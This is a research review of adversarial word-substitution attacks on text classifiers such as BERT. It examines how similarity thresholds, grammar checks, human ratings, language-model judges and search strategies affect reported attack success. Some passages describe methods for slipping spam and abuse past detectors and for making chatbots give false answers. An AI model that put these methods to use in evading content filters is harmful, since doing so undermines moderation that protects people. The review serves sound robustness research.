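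LanguageTool is meant to catch ungrammatical adversarial examples. Chiang and Lee tested it on 1,039 news stories in which it had found no errors, changing the verbs by a rule that always produces a mistake. They introduced an average of 4.37 errors per story, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97. Morris and colleagues state that TFAdjusted introduces grammatical errors in 0 percent of its outputs, but that figure counts only errors that LanguageTool can find. They concede that the checker has trouble with the MR dataset in particular, whose reviews are already in lower case and split into separate tokens.

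Removing the grammar check made little difference, possibly because the similarity limits already exclude most ungrammatical texts or because LanguageTool misses most of those that remain.

Human readers report more grammatical errors than LanguageTool does. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about texts altered by nine attacks. Participants who saw both the original and the altered text said that the attack had added grammatical errors in 40.6 percent of cases, whereas LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7 percent of the altered texts. But human judgments of grammar are not consistent either. When participants saw only the altered texts, they reported errors least often for BERT-Attack (23.7 percent). When they compared altered texts with the originals, they reported added errors most often for the same attack (55.4 percent),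 although the two parts of the survey used different texts.

A sentence threshold near 0.85 USE similarity, which is typical of published attacks, will let many changes of meaning through. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per news story and compared the text around each change with the original. The average USE similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher even when the replacements were random common words, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

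### The same word limit on other attacks

Hauser and colleagues took TextFooler's word-similarity threshold, a cosine of at least 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings, and added it to three attacks that had none. They ran TextAttack's recipes on BERT with 1,000 texts each from AG News and Yelp, excluding Yelp reviews of 80 words or more. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | AG News, original recipe | AG News, with limit | Yelp, original recipe | Yelp, with limit |
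|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99 | 84.99 | 90.47 | 90.47 |
| PWWS | 64.95 | 16.38 | 92.23 | 33.26 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43 | 20.72 | 93.47 | 49.53 |
| BAE | 14.27 | 0.32 | 31.50 | 0.41 |

On Yelp, BERT-Attack and PWWS are slightly ahead of TextFooler under their original settings, so the three attacks appear about equally strong. When all three have the same word limit, TextFooler appears far stronger, with the other two at least 40 points behind.

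The second comparison is also biased, because TextFooler takes its candidates from the same embeddings that the limit uses, so most of them are likely to pass. The other three attacks draw on WordNet or BERT, so fewer of their candidates pass. BAE also has to meet its strict USE threshold, and very few of BERT's suggestions satisfy both conditions. The limit removes many bad replacements from these attacks, but it also removes any good synonym that lies far from the original word in these embeddings.

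### Comparing with the original text

Hauser and colleagues then varied TextFooler's own constraints. They made the USE filter compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version, which stops the text from drifting, and then tried several pairs of thresholds.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Compared with | AG News (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.79 | 91.40 |
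| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 84.99 | 90.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 24.95 | 49.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.52 | 42.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.63 | 25.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.51 | 11.09 |

The first two rows show that TextFooler's USE filter has almost no effect in its usual form. Removing it raises the success rate by less than 4 points on AG News and less than 1 on Yelp. When the filter keeps the same threshold of 0.878 but compares against the original text, the success rate on AG News falls by 60 points, which is more than all the later threshold increases combined.

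The size of the drop makes sense given how many words TextFooler changes. When Hauser and colleagues attacked the training texts, TextFooler replaced 24 percent of the words on AG News (about ten in an average story) and 16 percent on Yelp (about seven). With more replacements, a text can drift further from the original, which may be why the drop is larger on AG News.

A paper that reports "USE similarity of at least 0.878" without saying which text was used for comparison therefore omits a setting that changes results by 40 to 60 points. Published descriptions disagree on this setting even for TextFooler, which Chiang and Lee list as comparing with the original text.

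### The dispute over strictness

Hauser and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that the usual constraints are too loose, but they object to how the new thresholds were chosen. Morris and colleagues looked for the similarity at which the average rating reaches "agree". Some changes below that point are also good, and a word-similarity threshold of 0.9 discards them all. In Hauser and colleagues' own ratings of 400 substitutions, changes with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to be valid, but people also accepted some with lower scores.

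The objection is sound, and the averaging also causes errors in the other direction, since some texts above the threshold will have ratings below 4. Any single cutoff produces both kinds of error. A cutoff that is too low counts texts whose meaning has changed as successful attacks, which makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Setting it too high makes the classifier look stronger, because the attack cannot use some fair paraphrases that would have fooled it.

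The Yelp results show how much the choice of thresholds matters. The success rate is 5.3 percent under TFAdjusted's constraints, and between 11 and 43 percent under the three raised pairs of thresholds that Hauser and colleagues tried. The gap is only approximate, because the two groups used different samples of reviews and trained their own classifiers. Their sentence thresholds are not comparable either, because TFAdjusted's 0.98 was set for a BERT encoder and Hauser and colleagues' 0.85 or 0.90 for USE. The word thresholds are on the same scale, and TFAdjusted's is higher, at 0.9 compared with 0.7 or 0.8.

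Hauser and colleagues report results at several threshold levels rather than naming one pair as correct. This is more useful than a single rate because a reader who prefers a different cutoff can see roughly what effect it would have. Both groups conclude that BERT is much more robust to synonym substitution than the original attack papers suggested.

Chiang and Lee's results cast doubt on whether a better threshold would solve the problem, because no threshold can separate wrong-sense synonyms from right-sense ones if their scores are similar. Chiang and Lee recommend choosing synonyms by sense, using sentence encoders that are sensitive to small changes in meaning, and testing each filter on deliberately faulty texts before relying on it.

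Another approach is to let the threshold vary. *SSCAE* (2024) describes an attack that computes its thresholds as it runs, and compares four rules for doing so, including one that uses an average and another a median. Such an attack has no single threshold to report, so anyone repeating it would need the exact rule.

### Same meaning or same label

Part of the disagreement is about what a threshold should preserve. Morris and colleagues asked whether the attack had preserved the text's meaning. For measuring a classifier's mistakes, it may be enough that the correct label stays the same. This is a weaker condition, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative.

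Dyrmishi and colleagues asked participants to label reviews altered by TextFooler and to rate how well the changes preserved the original meaning. Participants gave the altered reviews the correct label 85.9 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from the 88.8 percent for unaltered reviews. But they rated meaning preservation at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. TextFooler's loose constraints therefore look adequate for short reviews if an attack only has to preserve the label, but not if it also has to preserve the meaning.

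This result covers only sentiment in texts of up to 50 words. Rewording a sentence often leaves its sentiment label unchanged, because many different sentences share a label. In SNLI, replacing one noun can change whether one sentence follows from another, so a threshold that preserves labels in film reviews may not preserve them in SNLI.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks call for fewer or looser constraints than theirs. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, but a person sharing an illegal copy of a document does not need to hide the alterations, because the people downloading it know about them and only care that the content is intact.

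Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, apply this reasoning to security in general. Someone who posts abuse online wants it to get past the filter and still be understood by readers, and odd spelling hinders neither aim. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above keeping the changes small and the text fluent.

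They based a simple attack, ROCKET, on these priorities. It inserts spaces or stray characters into words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds unrelated words at the beginning or end of the text. A grammar and spelling checker would reject most of its output. They compared ROCKET with earlier attacks on BERT classifiers for tasks such as spam and hate speech. Each attack had access only to the classifier's decision, not its scores. People then rated from 0 to 2 how well the altered texts kept their harmful meaning.

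On one hate speech data set, ROCKET succeeded 72.4 percent of the time and BERT-Attack 56.8 percent. For toxic comments, ROCKET's texts scored 1.98 for preserving meaning and BERT-Attack's scored 0.35. Most of BERT-Attack's successes would therefore be useless to the attacker, because the texts no longer convey the abuse. Chen and colleagues ran BERT-Attack in OpenAttack, whose version has no USE threshold. A version with one might have kept more of the meaning but succeeded less often.

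Chen and colleagues reject the requirement that changes go unnoticed, but they still require the text to keep its meaning and consider this as important as the attack's success. Their argument weakens the case for grammar checks and limits on the amount of change when the attacker is a spammer or an abusive commenter, but it does not support attacks that change what the text says.

They also limit the argument to security. Researchers who want adversarial examples as extra training data may need small changes and natural text. Some attackers need these too, since spam and fake news work better when they read well. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise ask researchers to state which systems an attack targets and to justify their criteria for those targets. For a spam filter, that could mean a strict test of whether the sales pitch is preserved and no grammar check, while a study of how BERT handles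 ordinary paraphrases would need both checks.

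## Checking that counted successes preserve meaning

A text can pass every automatic filter and flip the prediction but still mean something different from the original. BAE has the strictest sentence filter of the five recipes compared earlier. But when Hauser and colleagues asked people whether single BAE substitutions preserved meaning, the average answer was 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, the lowest of the four attacks they tested.

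BAE takes its candidate words from BERT, which predicts words that fit into a sentence, and "bad" fits into "Today was a ___ day" just as well as "good" does.

### Rating one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues collected 100 pairs of words from each attack, pairing each original word with its replacement. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each pair on its own and rated their agreement that replacing the first word with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. For another 100 pairs per attack, five workers saw the words in an extract of 11 words before and after the change. Ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

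| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, words alone (%) | Rated above 5, in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0 | 3 |

All the averages are below neutral. Even for TextFooler, only about a quarter of substitutions scored 5 ("somewhat agree") or higher. PWWS matches TextFooler when workers see only the words but scores well below it when they see the words in context. The two columns come from different pairs, so some of that drop could be chance, but a drop is expected because PWWS looks up synonyms without checking which sense the text uses.

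The workers needed careful instructions. In a trial run, many of them agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit into the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining the difference between fitting into a sentence and preserving its meaning. They also mixed in pairs with an obvious answer, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who got these wrong.

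### From single changes to whole texts

An attack usually changes several words, so the share of acceptable substitutions is not the share of acceptable texts. Hauser and colleagues call a successful attack valid only if every one of its changes is valid. Let q be the share of acceptable single changes and p(i) the share of successful attacks that changed exactly i words. If each change is acceptable or not independently of the others, all i changes are acceptable with probability q^i, and therefore

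P(valid) = Σ p(i) · q^i, summed over i from 1 to the largest number of words changed.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, which gives:

- one change: 0.24, or 24 percent valid
- two changes: 0.24² = 0.058, or 5.8 percent
- three changes: 0.24³ = 0.014, or 1.4 percent

Most of the valid examples therefore come from texts with only one or two changes, and there are few such texts. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, these texts made up 11 percent of the successes on AG News and 26 percent on Yelp. Even if they all had just one change and the rest had three, only 3.9 percent of the AG News successes and 7.3 percent of the Yelp successes would be valid.

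The published estimate of the share of successes that preserve meaning by this standard is about 4 percent for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2 percent for BERT-Attack and about 1 percent for BAE. The value of q comes from only 100 substitutions, so its true value for TextFooler could plausibly be from 16 to 33 percent. Even at 33 percent, a text with three changes would have less than a 4 percent chance of being valid.

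The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the changes are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, since each change affects the ones that follow, but argue for two reasons that their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks. First, all the attacks except PWWS choose the final replacement to maximize sentence similarity, so the last change tends to be milder than the others. Second, the researchers expect people to be less willing to say a text has kept its meaning when it contains several changes, even if each one is acceptable.

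This defense does not account for acceptable changes clustering in certain texts. Suppose that 24 percent of the altered texts contained only acceptable changes and the rest contained none. The value of q would still be 0.24, but 24 percent of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. Real texts will be less extreme, but some surely have more words with close synonyms than others, and any such clustering pushes the true share of valid attacks above the estimate. Having people rate a sample of whole texts would have avoided the assumption of independence.

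The estimate also doesn't measure how many inputs have a valid adversarial example. TextFooler succeeded on 85 percent of AG News stories, and 4 percent of those successes is 3.4 percent of all the stories. But TextFooler stops at the first text that flips the prediction, while an attack with stricter constraints would reject that text and keep searching. TFAdjusted, which does this, succeeded on 5 to 15 percent of inputs.

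### Synonyms that do not fit the sense

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause of the low ratings by sorting the word replacements into types. They used a public collection of adversarial examples that other researchers had generated with TextAttack. They used a program to predict which WordNet sense each replaced word had in the original text, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense.

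PWWS replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 news stories to fool BERT. Only 20.2 percent of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the story, and 75.4 percent were synonyms for a different sense. In a story about a poisoned politician, PWWS changed the description of a scientist from "who analyzed his blood" to "who analyzed his lineage". It changed the start of a headline from "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

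An appendix gives slightly different figures for the same 26,600 words, along with the breakdown for three other attacks on BERT. The figures are percentages of replaced words.

| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 89.4 |
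| TFAdjusted | 4.3 | 9.6 | 43.2 | 42.9 |

The BAE row leaves out 0.3 percent that were antonyms. Chiang and Lee do not explain why the PWWS figures differ from those in their main text. PWWS takes all its replacements from WordNet, so the 6.7 percent in the last column are probably words that the sorting procedure failed to match.

TextFooler and BAE do badly because their candidate lists contain few synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced and retrieved 30 candidates for each. Among the 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms for the wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the word, and 27.22 were none of these. BERT's predictions contained even fewer right-sense synonyms, with an average of 0.14 when the original word was in the input and 0.08 when it was masked.

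The neighbours of "team" in the embeddings include "squad", but also "equipments" and "pc", and those of "sets" include "gambling" and "toys". TextFooler used lists like these to change "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

### Is WordNet too narrow a standard?

Chiang and Lee defend their use of WordNet by calling synonymy a minimum requirement. They say a listed synonym may still sound wrong in a particular sentence, but a word that is not a synonym is less likely to be a valid replacement. They did not ask people to rate the many words that fell outside all their categories.

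The ratings from Hauser and colleagues suggest that WordNet is too narrow for judging TextFooler. People accepted 24 percent of its substitutions in context, but only 0.8 percent are WordNet synonyms for the right sense. Adding wrong-sense synonyms and other forms of the same word brings the total to 9.1 percent. If the two samples are comparable, people accepted at least 15 in every 100 TextFooler substitutions that fit none of the WordNet relations Chiang and Lee counted. Results for TFAdjusted also suggest that WordNet is too narrow. Raters agreed, on average, that its changes to reviews preserved the meaning, yet only 4.3 percent of its replacements in news stories were right-sense synonyms in WordNet.

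The two standards nearly agree for PWWS. Between 16 and 20 percent of its replacements are valid according to WordNet, and people accepted 13 percent in context. Errors by the program that guesses each word's sense could also move words between the first two columns, and a replacement listed under a closely related sense may be harmless. The WordNet figures are therefore better evidence of where each attack's candidates come from than of the exact share that is valid. Still, by either standard, most replacements fail in all four attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied.

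### Why the filters do not catch them

Chiang and Lee's tests showed that neither a word threshold nor a USE threshold can reliably separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. These filters therefore cannot be relied on to correct a poor list of candidates, although filters could in principle do so.

Chiang and Lee repeated the USE test with two newer general-purpose encoders, one of them the highest-ranked in a popular library, and found the same overlap between the scores of good and bad changes. Two smaller encoders trained specifically to score sentence similarity distinguished antonyms from synonyms better, but the one whose results they discuss in detail still did not separate the right word sense from the wrong one. Comparing whole texts instead of 15-word windows only raised all the scores.

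LanguageTool missed most of the verb errors that Chiang and Lee introduced. It flagged no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers" or in a sentence whose main clause was "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal".

Learned measures of fluency can fail in the same way. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) first tried a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. It rated jumbles of unrelated words as very acceptable. They switched to the probability that the language model XLNet assigns to a sentence, which agreed well with human ratings of fluency. Even a good measure of fluency doesn't test whether meaning is preserved, because a fluent sentence can have the opposite sentiment from the original.

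### How the question changes the answer

Most attack papers included a human evaluation, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found that these were usually small, with two participants for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, and six for PWWS. Many also asked how "similar" the original and altered texts were, a wording that Morris and colleagues warn against. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" share three of their four words but have opposite meanings.

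Three later studies examined whether the changes preserve meaning, and all three included TextFooler. Their rating scales differ, so the last column of the table converts each average to a scale from 0 (the worst answer) to 100 (the best).

| Study | What people saw | Average for TextFooler | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Two whole texts, differences highlighted | 3.28 on 1–5 | 57 |
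| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Two whole texts of up to 50 words | 2.47 on 1–4 | 49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Two 11-word extracts, one changed word highlighted | 3.47 on 1–7 | 41 |

The harshest ratings came from the people who saw the least text and only one change. This counts against the argument that people become stricter as the number of changes grows, but it fits another point that Hauser and colleagues make, that workers will not bother with the details when given two long documents that differ in a few words. Hauser and colleagues consider it critical to show people the passages that changed.

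The conversion is crude, and the studies used different texts, classifiers and participants. None of the three groups reports showing the same texts with and without highlighting, or under both wordings, so the size of either effect is unknown. The finding that "people judged the meaning preserved" is hard to interpret unless the researchers also give the exact question, the answer scale and what was on the screen.

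Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited people with limited, professional and native proficiency in English. All three groups were about equally good at labeling altered reviews correctly, but native speakers gave lower ratings for preserved meaning than people with limited proficiency.

### Testing the label separately

A text can keep most of its meaning and still need a new label. Xu and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "tolerable" in a review, a small change that can turn praise into criticism. They argue that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial without a check on the label, since the attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful". The classifier's new prediction would then be correct.

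Morris and colleagues describe a case where even a perfect synonym changes the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time.

Xu and colleagues asked workers three questions about each altered review: whether it was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. Workers saw the original only for the first question, so it could not influence their answer about sentiment. They also judged the naturalness and sentiment of fifty unaltered reviews, which provided a baseline. To take part, workers had to answer at least eight of ten control questions correctly, and every later page contained another control question.

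Xu and colleagues tested TextFooler and two white-box attacks, one of them HotFlip, on an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. TextFooler and HotFlip preserved sentiment better than the third attack, but Xu and colleagues conclude that all three "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment of the review. They add that examples with reversed sentiment may be useless as extra training data because they do not expose a real weakness in the classifier.

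The larger survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows how much this varies between attacks. Participants labelled 88.8 percent of unaltered reviews correctly and 71.9 percent of altered ones. The drop came from five of the nine attacks:

- BAE and CLARE (a similar attack that also uses a language model's predictions): 55.4 percent each
- PSO: 63.5 percent
- BERT-Attack: 71.1 percent
- PWWS: 74.8 percent

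Guessing between two labels would give 50 percent accuracy, so participants could barely tell whether a review altered by BAE or CLARE was positive. For the other four attacks, including TextFooler, their accuracy was between 84.2 and 87.5 percent, not significantly below their accuracy on unaltered reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people lightly and heavily altered reviews equally often to study the effect of the modification rate, so these percentages do not describe a typical batch of attack output. They found that the rate had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label, although heavily altered reviews were less clear and kept less of the original meaning. A formula like q^i, in which validity falls with every extra change, may therefore suit a test of meaning but not a test of sentiment labels.

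The same kind of check works for tasks without fixed labels. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studies systems that answer questions about a passage. Two people read the altered passage and try to answer the question. They may leave the answer blank if it is no longer in the passage, and a third person decides when they disagree. If people can still find the correct answer but a system cannot, the system has made a genuine mistake.

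### Language models as judges

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, some recent studies use a language model instead. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for cases where the victim model returns only a label, and cites a language model's assessment as evidence that the altered texts keep their meaning and are easy to understand. An outside judge is needed because the attack searches for texts with high USE similarity, few new LanguageTool errors and low perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is). Good scores on those measures show that the search worked, but they don't establish that the texts kept their meaning.

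A model judge needs checking against people. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a check on 150 examples in which a model and two people judged whether altered inputs to a chatbot were equivalent to the originals. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The two people's kappa with each other was 0.634, so the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Equivalence was evidently harder for the two people to agree on than whether the chatbot's answer contained a hallucination, for which their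 kappa was 0.792.

Similar kappas can hide a consistent bias. *SECA* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites questions so that a language model gives false answers. Its model judge had kappas of 0.735 and 0.629 with two people. The judge accepted every rewrite that either person considered equivalent to the original question. One person rejected 23 percent of the rewrites it accepted and the other rejected 32 percent, so all of the judge's disagreements with them favoured the attack.

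Judges can also do much worse on adversarial text than on the text used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with human labels in tests of whether attacks can make a chatbot produce harmful answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance and inflated the attacks' success rates. Judging harm is a different task from judging whether two texts have the same meaning, so the result does not apply directly here. It is still a reason to validate a judge on output from the attack under study.

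One remedy in that paper is to correct the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In *SECA*, one person confirmed 77.4 percent of the judge's positive verdicts and another confirmed 67.7 percent. If a judge with that precision counted an attack as successful on 50 percent of inputs, the corrected rate would be between 34 and 39 percent.

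## Comparing search methods and query costs

Researchers have to run different searches in the same search space to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues did this for TextFooler and the genetic attack, the published ranking reversed.

### TextFooler and the genetic attack under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler outperformed the genetic attack by 2.7 points on IMDB. Morris and colleagues later ran both search methods against a BERT classifier on 1,000 MR reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with the stricter constraints of TFAdjusted.

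| Constraints | Search method | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search has the higher success rate in both cases, though the 1.4-point gap under strict constraints could be sampling error. Changing the constraints shifts the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's published rate was higher because its constraints were lenient.

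Their test differs from the original experiment, which used LSTMs and much longer reviews. But in a larger benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which includes an LSTM and longer reviews, the genetic search beats TextFooler's type of search in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The genetic search needs 42 times as many queries as TextFooler's search under the loose constraints and 164 times as many under the strict ones. TextFooler's count falls to 27 under the strict constraints because few replacements are left to try. Ranking the words probably accounts for most of those queries, since MR reviews average about 20 words. The genetic search's count rises under the strict constraints, probably because it continues for up to 20 rounds when it finds no successful attack.

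### How each search works

Yoo and colleagues compared five search methods to find out which one researchers should choose. They gave the number of queries each method can need in terms of W, the number of words in the text, and T, the largest number of permitted replacements for a word.

- Greedy search tries every replacement for every word, keeps the one altered text that hurts the correct label most, and starts again from there. A round takes up to W·T queries and there can be W rounds, so the total grows with W²·T.
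- Beam search works the same way but keeps the b best texts after each round instead of one, so it grows with b·W²·T.
- Greedy search with word importance ranking, which TextFooler uses, puts the words in order first and then goes through them once. It grows with W·T.
- Genetic search keeps a population of p texts for g rounds. In each round, it picks one word at random in each text and tries all of that word's replacements, so it grows with g·p·T.
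- Particle swarm optimization (PSO) also keeps a population, but scores the replacements for every word in each text before choosing one. It grows with g·p·W·T.

For a 20-word review with ten replacements per word, these formulas give at most 200 queries for ranked search (plus any used to rank the words), 4,000 for greedy search and 32,000 for beam search with a width of eight. With a population of 60 and 20 rounds, the settings Yoo and colleagues used, the limit is 12,000 for genetic search and 240,000 for PSO. Most attacks use far fewer queries because the label flips early or the constraints rule out many replacements.

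Under these formulas, making the review ten times as long raises the query limit tenfold for ranked search and a hundredfold for greedy search. The limit for genetic search stays the same because that search changes one word per text in each round, regardless of length.

### Five ways to rank words

Versions of ranked search differ in how they measure a word's importance. Yoo and colleagues tested four and added random order as a baseline.

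- Placeholder: replace the word with a token for unknown words and record how far the score for the correct label falls. This takes one query per word.
- Deletion: delete the word and record the fall. This also takes one query per word.
- PWWS: multiply the fall from the placeholder by the largest fall that any permitted replacement for that word produces. This takes one query per word plus one for every replacement.
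- Gradient: use the model's internal parameters to compute how sensitive its error is to the word. This needs white-box access but no separate query for each word.
- Random order: this takes no queries.

PWWS tries every replacement in the text before it changes anything, so the number of queries it needs depends mainly on the text. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran PWWS on MR reviews against three kinds of classifier, and it averaged between 285 and 286 queries on all three. TextFooler's average ranged from 98 to 145, because it stops sooner when the classifier is easier to fool.

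### Results in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues tested every search method in three search spaces, which took replacement words from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet. All three required a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word.

Every similarity threshold is 0.9, but the measures differ between search spaces. The embedding space has one threshold for word similarity and another for BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching their words' BERT vectors. The HowNet space has only the BERTScore threshold. The WordNet space has a threshold on the angular similarity of Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) vectors, where 0.9 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees.

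Yoo and colleagues set no word-similarity threshold for HowNet and WordNet because they assumed that words from a curated database would be similar enough. That assumption is doubtful, at least for WordNet, because Chiang and Lee later found that about three-quarters of the replacements made by PWWS, which uses WordNet, were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for Yelp, MR and SNLI and LSTMs for Yelp and MR, which makes 15 combinations of model, data set and search space. They used 500 texts from MR and 1,000 each from Yelp and SNLI. The table shows success rates against BERT in percent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

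| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, embeddings | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) | 20.6 (35) | 78.6 (214) | 59.4 (69) |
| Beam of eight | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) | 21.8 (175) | 81.2 (632) | 65.8 (303) |
| Ranked, placeholder | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) | 17.8 (28) | 53.6 (58) | 55.6 (40) |
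| Ranked, deletion | 33.7 (189) | 91.9 (364) | 54.3 (238) | 17.0 (29) | 53.6 (59) | 54.0 (40) |
| Ranked, PWWS | 35.3 (259) | 95.1 (1,300) | 58.2 (395) | 21.0 (41) | 73.6 (205) | 58.2 (71) |
| Ranked, gradient | 33.2 (55) | 77.6 (189) | 53.7 (94) | 19.8 (14) | 56.6 (46) | 53.4 (24) |
| Random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) | 17.6 (12) | 48.8 (49) | 53.4 (24) |
| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) | 21.8 (516) | 80.0 (1,670) | 65.6 (1,063) |
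| PSO | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) | 21.8 (2,413) | 82.4 (2,039) | 65.4 (2,078) |

The search space usually affects attack success more than the search method does. On Yelp, deletion ranking succeeds 33.7 percent of the time with counter-fitted embeddings and 91.9 percent with HowNet, a difference of 58 points. Within the embedding space, the best and worst search methods differ by 17 points. Random order in the HowNet space succeeds 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for PSO in the embedding space. A paper that introduced random order together with HowNet could therefore have presented random order as a big improvement on PSO.

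The choice of search can still make a large difference. On MR with HowNet, random order succeeds 48.8 percent of the time, deletion ranking 53.6 percent and PWWS 73.6 percent. PWWS gains its 20 points over deletion ranking by using 205 queries instead of 59. Plain greedy search uses only slightly more queries than PWWS, 214, and succeeds 78.6 percent of the time.

PWWS uses more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and has a higher success rate in only two, so Yoo and colleagues question whether it is worth using. The genetic search uses more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 combinations and has a higher success rate in one. PSO's success rate is on average 1.2 points higher than beam search's, but PSO needs about six times as many queries, even excluding one extreme case on SNLI.

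White-box access helps little with ranking. Placeholder and deletion ranking do at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations, although gradient ranking uses fewer queries.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for anything longer. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they suggest beam search or PSO for long texts. Beam search also changes the smallest share of words. They did not ask people to rate the altered texts, so the high success rates with HowNet do not show how often BERT fails on valid adversarial examples.

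### When the constraints leave little to search

In the MR column for embeddings, beam search, genetic search and PSO all reach 21.8 percent. Such different methods would be unlikely to match unless they had found nearly every adversarial example in the search space.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) found that with a word threshold of 0.9, a word has on average only 0.72 possible replacements. The search space for a 20-word review then contains at most 1.72^20, or about 51,000, versions before any other constraint applies. With 50 replacements per word, it would contain about 10^34.

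Berger and colleagues also tested simple baselines under the constraints. One, which samples random replacements several times, succeeded on 17.3 percent of MR reviews, compared with 17.0 percent for deletion ranking. A more elaborate search, based on methods that estimate a gradient from the model's outputs, brought no improvement. Without the constraints, nearly every search method reached a success rate of about 100 percent.

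They conclude that the benchmark is too constrained to show which search is better. Their conclusion is convincing for short reviews in the embedding space, where all the searches that Yoo and colleagues tried fall between 17.0 and 21.8 percent. Removing the constraints does not help rank the searches either, because the space then contains so many adversarial examples that almost any method finds one.

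Search methods do differ between these extremes. When Berger and colleagues lowered the thresholds to 0.7 in an appendix, beam search succeeded 90.2 percent of the time on MR and random search 63.9 percent. In the benchmark's own HowNet space, success rates on MR range from 48.8 to 82.4 percent across methods. On Yelp, whose reviews are longer, success rates span 17 points even with a word threshold of 0.9. Their criticism therefore applies to one of the three search spaces, mainly on short texts.

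Lv and colleagues add evidence from long texts by running one of the random methods from Berger and colleagues against BERT on IMDB reviews. BERT still classified 62.8 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 11.7 percent under BufferSearch, Lv and colleagues' own attack. The random method averaged 125 queries and BufferSearch averaged 502, so the random method's fewer attempts may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

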